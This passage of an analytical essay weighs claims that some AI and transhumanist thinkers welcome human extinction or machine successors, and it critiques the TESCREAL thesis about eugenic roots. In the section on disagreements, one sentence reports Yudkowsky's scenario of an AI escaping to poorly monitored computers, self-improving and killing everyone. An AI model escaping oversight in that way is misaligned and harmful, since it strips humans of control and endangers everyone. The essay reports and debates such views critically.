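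The remark also shows which of his early views he gave up. In 1998 he was prepared to accept whatever a superintelligence did because he thought it would know what was right, a belief he has since rejected. But in 2000 he had suggested that humanity might share the goal of creating something better even if it killed us, and he seems to still hold a version of that idea. He now insists that the successors must really be better, and thinks they almost certainly wouldn't be if anyone built them soon.

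### Extinctionists in 2003

Charles Rubin made a similar charge in The New Atlantis two decades before Torres, in an article subtitled "On the project to make human beings extinct". He called Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil "extinctionists", along with Gregory Paul and Earl Cox, who wrote *Beyond Humanity* (1996). He found their prediction that humanity would end less striking than their "wholehearted advocacy of that result".

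Rubin had already noticed the redefinition that Torres objects to. Paul and Cox wrote that a better and more competitive organism would crowd people out of their niche on Earth, but that this would end only humanity's "physical existence as a biological life form". So for them, humanity could outlast every human body, and they didn't regret this extinction with successors.

Kurzweil fits the label much less well. Rubin focused on Kurzweil's forecast that "we will be software" and argued that the word "we" is unjustified. He wrote that a lemur could not have imagined a good human life, and that we have far more in common with our lemur-like ancestors than with the machines that are supposed to succeed us. If Rubin is right, the future that Kurzweil promises his readers will not include them.

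This is an argument that Kurzweil is mistaken about survival, not that he wants people to die. Someone who recommends a procedure because he believes people will survive it doesn't want them to die, even if he is wrong. Rubin might answer that Kurzweil should have checked whether they would survive, which is reasonable given Kurzweil's own doubts about copying, but Rubin would then be accusing him of negligence.

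Rubin also complained that these writers describe a world that people like themselves would enjoy. He asked whether their "we" included a Chinese peasant. He retold a Jewish story about a pious carter who dies, is granted his dearest wish in the World to Come, and goes on being a carter. The carter might well refuse to become software, and would have no reason to think his life had been a failed attempt at something better.

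Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever* (2025) makes a different accusation. Becker, who trained as an astrophysicist, thinks that superintelligence, immortality and cities on Mars are mostly bad science, and that billionaires like these stories because they promise an escape from death and every other limit. He objects that an endless future makes the problems of people alive now seem small. That could be true even if nobody wants humanity gone, and the advocate in his book who plans to rebuild his dead father from letters and DNA seems to want the opposite. If Becker is right that the machines aren't coming, Torres's warning about who will replace us is also much less urgent, although people are still spending money on trying to build them.

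### The claims beside the passages

The table compares some of these accusations with the words they are based on. The fifth row tests a common suspicion about Yudkowsky against a text he wrote in his youth, which the 2025 review doesn't cite.

| Claim | Passage | Date and context | Author's stance | Retraction | How far the claim holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec welcomes human extinction and wants to help it along (Truthdig, The New Atlantis) | "cheerfully concludes that the human race is in its last century" | 1989 article, describing himself | Works for it | None known | It holds, though he expected a gentle end and thought little would be lost |
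| Kurzweil advocates extinction (The New Atlantis) | "we will be software" | Forecast of 1999 about life after uploading | Prefers merger with machines | None known | It fails as a claim about his wishes; the result would be extinction only if uploads aren't us |
| Schmidhuber is on the spectrum of pro-extinctionism (Truthdig) | "humans will not remain the crown of creation" | Remark about the long run | Accepts succession | None known | It fails, because it reads a forecast as a wish |
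| Page wants AI to take over even if humanity ends (Truthdig) | "natural and desirable next step" | Tegmark's summary, 2017, of a private argument | Prefers digital life, according to Tegmark | No published account of his own | Unproven |
| Yudkowsky would accept whatever a superintelligence did to people | "What matters is that the intelligence exist" | Mailing-list post, 1998, aged 19 | Works for the Singularity and accepts the result | Yes | It holds for the early texts only |
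| Yudkowsky would sacrifice humanity for better beings (Truthdig) | "I would ultimately make that trade-off" | Spoken answer, probably January 2025 | Accepts it on strict conditions; campaigns for a halt | None known | It holds for an imaginary choice, not for anything he proposes to do |
| Effective accelerationism has no need of humans (Truthdig) | "Yes. Correct." | Guillaume Verdon on X, December 2022, asked whether future consciousness could be non-human | Works for machine minds | The movement's newsletter denies wanting to get rid of humans | It shows indifference to the species, not a wish to end it |

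The charge fits Moravec in the ordinary senses of "humanity" and "extinction". His line about the last century is a joke at his own expense and would be weak evidence alone, but he said much the same thing seriously for over a decade, while building robots that he hoped would hasten the outcome.

### Is it true that nobody wants this?

Defenders often answer that no serious person wants humans to disappear. Truthdig collects several denials from effective accelerationists. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote in 2023 that the movement isn't about replacing humans with robots, and that more technology means more humans as well as more AIs. One issue of the movement's newsletter answered the question of whether it wanted to get rid of humans with "We are humans, and we love humans." Another issue said the movement "isn't human-centric" and that any flourishing consciousness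 is good.

Torres suspects that the friendlier statements are marketing. Some may be, but anyone can join the movement by adding a few letters to a username, so it will include people who disagree. Tan may sincerely believe that people will prosper. Verdon said on a podcast in 2023 that he expected "some other form of life" to settle the stars because humans are poorly adapted to other planets, though his forecast leaves room for people to stay on Earth.

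The charge is true of some advocates. Moravec wanted humans to disappear, Shiller argued for it, and Faggella would hand over the future to a worthy enough machine. The evidence on how many people in the AI industry agree with them is poor.

Much of the evidence for this charge comes from journalists. *Wired* reported in June 2025 on a symposium about worthy successors that Faggella held in a San Francisco mansion, with around a hundred guests. In October 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* described researchers who are cheerful about AI replacing us, including Richard Sutton. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier told the paper that only a small number of people believe humans should get out of the way, but that they hold very influential positions. Lanier knows the industry well, so his impression is some evidence. But guests at the symposium may have come to argue or socialize, and newspapers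 are more likely to report shocking dinner conversations than dull ones.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who has worked on extinction risk for years, has given the closest thing to an estimate of how common such views are. In 2023 he estimated from memory that more than 5 per cent of the AI professionals he had talked to about the subject had argued that human extinction from AI would be morally okay, and that about another 5 per cent had argued it would be good.

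His estimate is useful because he distinguished acceptance from preference and had heard the arguments himself. But he didn't conduct a survey or choose the people at random, and anyone willing to discuss extinction with him probably had unusual opinions about it. People also defend positions in conversation that they would never act on. The numbers might be small, too. If he had talked to 200 people, 5 per cent would be ten of them, and even with a random sample of that size, the true figure could be anywhere between about 3 and 9 per cent. His estimate is enough to show that some people in the profession hold the view, but not to calculate how many.

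AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary, makes the broader claim that a large fraction of people in AI development are utilitarians or lean that way, and that such people might risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful AIs. Utilitarianism can lead to that conclusion, as Shulman and Bostrom acknowledged. But it has also led Bostrom to put preventing existential catastrophe ahead of almost everything else, and Shulman and Bostrom recommended reserving a share of the world's wealth for humans. To learn whether people in AI development would risk human extinction, one would have to ask them about that risk as well as their moral theory.

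A well-known case rests on Peter Thiel's hesitation in a June 2025 interview. The *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked Thiel, an investor and early funder of Yudkowsky's institute, whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel paused for long enough that Douthat remarked on it. Asked again whether the human race should survive, he said yes, then added that he would also like to solve people's problems radically. He spoke of the transhumanist ideal of turning the natural body into an immortal one.

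A clip that stops before the "yes" makes him sound as if he wants humanity to end. His full answer is consistent with wanting people to live forever and being unsure whether the result would still count as the human race. It is still a strange question to hesitate over, and viewers could reasonably find the pause alarming. But he said nothing during the pause that can be checked, so it can't establish that he holds any of the four stances.

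Scott Alexander is a clearer example of what Torres has in mind, because he takes the danger from AI seriously and would still accept successors. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), he calls optimistic a future in which humans may eventually die out while machines and cyborgs settle the galaxy. Besides his conditions about consciousness and culture, he wrote that he would be most willing to accept replacement by an AI that "didn't want to replace us by force". He openly accepts human extinction if the successors meet his conditions, which is very different from wanting people dead.

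He is less hopeful about merger, which many advocates offer as the reason nobody needs to disappear. He pointed out that people have never merged with their swords, cars or laptops, even though a surgeon could put a sword in somebody's arm. For about ten years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat the program alone, but now the human adds nothing. If the same happens with thinking in general, a person who merges with an AI would only slow it down. The advocates who promise that we will be the posthumans would then be wrong, even though they meant the promise kindly.

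## The charge of a single ideology with eugenic roots

Torres's charge about extinction is part of a larger one, made with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. They argue that transhumanism, singularitarianism and five other movements form a single bundle that descends from the twentieth-century eugenics movement and drives the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Their paper, "The TESCREAL Bundle: Eugenics and the Promise of Utopia through Artificial General Intelligence", appeared in April 2024 in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue of First Monday.

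The acronym TESCREAL was already in use by then. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, which the Center for Genetics and Society republished, Torres noted that the investor Marc Andreessen had called himself a "TESCREAList" on his Twitter profile.

### Seven movements and two waves

This table of the seven movements draws on notes on the paper by Globaia.

| Movement | Beginning | Main idea | Leading figures |
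|---|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | 1957 (the word), late 1980s (the movement) | People should use technology to exceed their present limits | Julian Huxley, Max More |
| Extropianism | 1988 | Intelligence and order should grow without limit, with free markets to help | Max More, Tom Morrow |
| Singularitarianism | 1991 (the word) | Self-improving AI will soon surpass people | Ray Kurzweil, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
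| Cosmism (modern) | 2010 | Posthuman minds should spread through the universe and remake it | Ben Goertzel |
| Rationalism | 2009 | People can train themselves to reason better | Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Effective altruism | 2011 | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good | William MacAskill, Toby Ord |
| Longtermism | Late 2010s | Shaping the far future matters more than almost anything else | Nick Bostrom, William MacAskill |

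Eugenics is the attempt to improve a human population by changing what its members inherit. In her summary, *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), the human rights consultant Anuja Jaiswal explains that Gebru and Torres divide its history into two waves. The first wave began with the Victorian scientist Francis Galton and declined in the 1970s. Its supporters wanted "fit" people to have more children and tried to stop "unfit" people from having any. In 1927, the United States Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilise Carrie Buck, a young woman whom officials had labelled feeble-minded. The second wave began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to offer improvements within a single generation.

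Second-wave eugenicists say they don't share the prejudices of the first wave. Gebru and Torres doubt this, and their main example is the TESCREAL bundle. They link its movements to one another and to the first wave through shared ancestry, people and values. The values include a belief in a coming utopia or apocalypse and a preoccupation with intelligence.

### Julian Huxley

The best evidence of a common ancestry is the career of the biologist Julian Huxley. He popularised the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay, in which he wrote, "The human species can, if it wishes, transcend itself." From 1959 to 1962 he was president of the British Eugenics Society. Transhumanists haven't hidden the connection with Huxley, and Bostrom quotes the same passage in his history of the movement.

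An idea's origins are a good reason to check what other beliefs came with it, but they don't prove that people who hold the idea today share its originators' other opinions. Huxley was also the first head of UNESCO, and in 1961, while he was president of the Eugenics Society, he helped to found the World Wildlife Fund. Few people would consider the fund's conservation work eugenic. Galton developed correlation and regression, which researchers now use to detect racial bias in software.

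A defender of the paper could answer that regression, unlike Huxley's and Bostrom's transhumanism, isn't a plan to improve the human species. This is a fair point, but it is about what the two men wanted and would be just as strong if Bostrom had never heard of Huxley.

The proposed lineage is also incomplete. Effective altruism draws heavily on the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued in a 1972 essay on famine that people in rich countries should give away much more of their money. That argument doesn't come from Huxley, although Singer's views on disabled newborns have drawn separate accusations of eugenics.

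*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a reply posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the same method to Gebru and Torres. It traces what they say about the bundle to older arguments about determinism and Christian postmillennialism, the belief that Christ will return after a golden age on Earth. Even if that history is right, it doesn't show that Gebru and Torres are wrong.

### Members and money

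There is much better evidence that the same people moved between these movements. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both wrote to the Extropians' mailing list in the 1990s and then started groups of their own. Bostrom later helped to create longtermism, and in 2009 Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, the website where the rationalist community formed. Goertzel, who wrote *A Cosmist Manifesto*, had taken part in Extropian discussions and worked for Yudkowsky's institute.

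They also shared some donors. Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, funded rationalist organisations, and Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, was among the top donors to Yudkowsky's institute. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, has funded effective altruism through the foundation Open Philanthropy.

These writers influenced people who now build advanced AI. Sam Altman has said that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI" and was "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI, according to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026). Many of the people who left OpenAI to found Anthropic had ties to effective altruism, and Torres calls Anthropic "essentially an EA company".

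However, most of the people in this evidence are founders, writers or donors, and the groups' leaders may overlap far more than their members do. If the same five people ran a town's chess club, choir and food bank, a reporter could fairly call them a clique, but a food bank donor might not know that the town has a choir. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, joked on a podcast in December 2024 that he had never met a cosmist but was apparently great friends with them.

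Jaiswal reports that current and former billionaires, including Moskovitz, Thiel, Musk and Andreessen, have contributed tens of billions of dollars to the bundle. That total can hide important differences. Moskovitz, for example, has paid for malaria nets, funded research on the dangers of AI and invested in an AI company for profit, and these do not obviously support the same thing.

### Race and declining intelligence

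The most damaging evidence about values is an email that Bostrom sent to the Extropians' mailing list in 1996, when he was 23. He wrote that he believed black people were less intelligent than white people. He was discussing how bluntly people should state offensive opinions, and he used a racial slur to show how listeners would interpret such a claim.

In January 2023 he published an apology that repudiated the email and called the slur repulsive. He said he did not support eugenics "as the term is commonly understood". He said he wasn't an expert on whether genes contribute to differences in ability between groups, and left the question to others. Many readers thought that, in apologising for a racist claim, he should have said it was false.

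According to Globaia, Gebru and Torres also cite messages sent to the list in 1996 in which leading figures ranked races by intelligence. They cite members who worried that the media would brand transhumanists "neo-eugenics, racist, neo-nazi, etc." This worry is harder to interpret, because members could have feared the label whether or not it was accurate.

Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks has a section on "dysgenic" pressures, the idea that a population's inherited abilities fall because less able people have more children. He wrote that in some places people with greater intellectual achievements seemed to have fewer children, and that humanity might eventually become a "less brainy but more fertile species". He then played down the danger, pointing out that IQ scores had risen dramatically over the past century and concluding that human evolution is too slow for the problem to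 matter before other developments overtake it. Globaia mentions in its notes that he listed this danger alongside nuclear war, but not that he played it down.

He proposed no policy to discourage anyone from having children. But this was one of the first wave's main worries, and he took it seriously enough to give it a section in a list of threats to humanity's future. The passage looks worse when read after the 1996 email.

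Gebru and Torres also note that the Centre for Effective Altruism tested a scheme for scoring people by their expected usefulness. According to Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, a candidate would have lost points for an average IQ of 100 and could earn them only for an IQ above 120. This supports the claim that part of the movement was preoccupied with IQ. But the scheme ranked people as potential recruits, not potential parents, so calling it eugenics is a stretch.

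Belief in superintelligence can also make differences between people seem less important. Yudkowsky has argued that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is tiny on a scale that runs from a mouse to a superintelligence. First-wave eugenicists thought a nation's future depended on that gap. But Bostrom's email shows that a person can expect superintelligence and still rank races by intelligence.

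### Coercion and reproductive choice

The first wave of eugenics did its worst harm by force, which transhumanist texts reject. More's principles rule out coercion, and the Transhumanist Declaration favours leaving reproductive choices to individuals. The *Transhumanist FAQ*, which Bostrom edited in 2003, condemns the coercive eugenic programmes of the past and rejects their "racialist and classist assumptions", but defends parents who screen embryos in the hope of having a healthy, happy and talented child.

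These statements are strong evidence that transhumanists do not want to sterilise people. They are weaker evidence about attitudes, because someone can oppose force and still think it would be better if certain kinds of people were not born. Free choices can also produce a result that first-wave eugenicists would have wanted. In Denmark, where almost all pregnant women accept screening for Down's syndrome, only 18 children with the condition were born in 2019, according to *The Atlantic*. Many disabled people find such figures frightening, and their objection also applies to embryo selection. But it applies equally to ordinary Danish medicine, and few of those parents can have been influenced by transhumanists such as Max More.

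In the Truthdig article *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, Torres argues that if powerful people in rich countries carried out the longtermist programme, they would bring about more or less what the old eugenicists hoped for: more uniform societies, less freedom, greater global inequality and more entrenched white supremacy. The forecast about inequality could well come true if only the rich can afford enhancement. That would be a good reason to oppose the programme or insist on wide access, but it wouldn't show that longtermists want the inequality.

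### Hughes, Sennesh and Brennan

James Hughes, the sociologist who wanted governments to make enhancement available to everyone, and the researcher Eli Sennesh replied to the critics in June 2023 in "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL". They called the acronym a left-wing conspiracy theory that groups together philosophies with incompatible principles. Hughes's own politics support the claim of incompatibility, since the early Extropians wanted much less government and he wants more.

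"Conspiracy theory" is too strong because it suggests secret coordination. Gebru and Torres rely heavily on published texts and reported donations, and they accept that people working on AGI may not realise how close they are to these ideas. Hughes and Sennesh were still disputing the acronym two years later on Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times?* (2025), where they also discussed the limits of "bourgeois futurism" and possible alternatives. If "transhumanist" comes to mean a Silicon Valley billionaire, left-wing transhumanists such as Hughes will struggle to be heard.

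Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer, was less critical of the acronym in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* (2024). Brennan imagined explaining American politics to a medieval peasant, who would notice that Republicans and Democrats agree about elections, free speech and equal laws. An outsider might likewise notice assumptions that people in Silicon Valley share without realizing it, such as that human minds aren't unique and that minds descended from ours should settle other stars. But Brennan thought Torres was wrong to treat anyone who believes one of these ideas as believing them all, since an effective altruist may worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman.

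Brennan also argued that Torres mistakes thought experiments for plans. Yudkowsky has argued that torturing one person would be better than letting an unimaginably large number of people each get a speck of dust in the eye. Philosophers discuss cases like this to test their principles, and nobody will ever face that choice. Members of these movements talk about "getting off the crazy train", which means refusing to follow an argument to a monstrous conclusion.

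By Brennan's own account, the people Brennan defends find it hard to say why they stop following their reasoning where they do. This weakens the defence. Brennan is probably right that very few of them would kill for a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction, but if they can't name the principle that stops them, outsiders have to trust their good sense.

The essay ends by attacking Torres's own politics. Torres had called for people "to slow down or completely halt further technological innovation", and Brennan asked what would then happen to premature babies in intensive care. Torres should answer that question, but the description of the bundle could be true even if Torres's alternative is unattractive.

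### How far the members disagree

Yudkowsky and Andreessen disagree about almost everything to do with risk. Yudkowsky wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, while Andreessen thinks people who delay AI are responsible for the deaths it could have prevented. *Why They Disagree* (2025) compares their arguments point by point. Andreessen thinks claims about extinction are untestable and contradict one another. Yudkowsky describes a specific scenario in which an AI escapes to poorly monitored computers, improves itself there and kills everyone.

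In 2026 Brennan told Religion News Service that Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did. Two years earlier, Brennan had listed several assumptions the two men shared, including that the future would get very strange very quickly. If the later description is right, they have less in common than Brennan had suggested.

Singularity advocates are similarly divided over whether machines should succeed humans. Effective accelerationists declared on an early website, "We have no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure." Yudkowsky, by contrast, thinks that a future that didn't inherit human values in detail would be almost worthless. If a machine killed everyone and filled the galaxy with factories that feel nothing, Yudkowsky would consider it a catastrophe, but the accelerationists' declaration gives no reason to regret it.

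Torres accepts that these people quarrel, but compares them to "family members who share most everything else". In Torres's view, effective altruists and accelerationists disagree mainly about when to build superintelligence, and both hope for a civilisation spread across many galaxies. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, quotes Torres as calling their visions of the future "more or less identical". Brennan partly agreed that the groups are alike, and remarked that Lutherans most hate other kinds of Lutheran.

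These disagreements limit the claim of a single ideology but don't refute it. Catholics and Lutherans have fought wars against each other, and both are still Christians. But one member's words aren't evidence of what another believes. A nurse who gives a tenth of her salary to buy malaria nets and has never thought about other galaxies belongs to the bundle as an effective altruist, but nobody can learn her views from the accelerationists' website. If the bundle is defined by wanting to settle space, she isn't in it. If belonging to any of the seven movements is enough, the members have no common goal.

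Torres also includes effective accelerationism in the bundle, though it isn't in the acronym and its founders meant it partly to mock effective altruism. It is hard to imagine what would be evidence against the movements' unity if a movement that began by mocking another is evidence for it.

### The conclusion about general AI

In their abstract, Gebru and Torres urge researchers to work on "defined tasks for which we can develop safety protocols" instead of AGI. They argue that engineers can test a system only if they know what it is for. A company can crash-test a child's car seat because everyone agrees what the seat should do in a crash, but nobody can write a complete set of tests for a machine that is supposed to do everything.

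This argument does not depend on the claim about eugenic roots, so someone who rejects that claim can still accept it. The obvious reply is that companies already sell computers without testing every program they might run, and governments deal with dangerous uses separately. That reply works for a machine that waits for instructions, but less well for one that acts by itself.

The history matters more to explaining why companies are trying to build AGI at all. Gebru and Torres argue that TESCREAL ideologies drive the race, even though many people in it don't hold them. Altman's remarks about Yudkowsky support the claim that these ideas helped to start OpenAI. But Alan Turing and I. J. Good wrote about machines with human abilities long before an organised transhumanist movement existed, and a company may pursue AGI just because it expects enormous profits. So the race might well continue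 even if everyone in it lost interest in the Singularity.

Gebru and Torres also complain that companies use talk of extinction to present themselves as "AI safety" organisations while avoiding responsibility for harm they cause now. They mention the exploitation of workers, the environmental cost of large models, and unsafe results that harm marginalised groups most. Someone could investigate each of these complaints without knowing what the companies' founders believe about posthumans.

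### Reception in 2025 and 2026

Several scholars who were already critical of AGI or of the AI safety movement have cited the paper. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists it in its references. *Whose Safety?* (2026) uses it to ask whom the AI safety movement intends to save. It also draws on the theorist Sylvia Wynter to argue that the bundle promises to liberate all of humanity, but that its idea of "Man" excludes Black and marginalised people.

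Other writers have focused more on the comparison with religion. The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026) discusses Torres's claim that atheists invented a "secular religion" because their lives lacked the meaning that traditional religion provides, and notes how often Andreessen's manifesto repeats "we believe", like a creed. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard, told Religion News Service that the movement was more influential than most of the world's religions. Brennan had already objected that atheists have looked for meaning in improving the world since at least 1933, when the first Humanist Manifesto appeared, and that doing so is not sinister.

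Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, told the same reporter that the concept is "highly polemical" and leaves out many strands in the history of AI that don't fit it. He also thought that few scholars had engaged with it seriously because Gebru and Torres attack people who disagree with them on social media. Torres replied that the term is still fairly new and is increasingly used. Its growing use is evidence of influence, but people who cite a paper haven't necessarily checked its historical claims.

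As of May 2026, Torres had an entry on TESCREAL forthcoming in the *Oxford Research Encyclopedia*. It will help establish the term, but because Torres wrote it, it isn't an independent judgement on whether the bundle exists.
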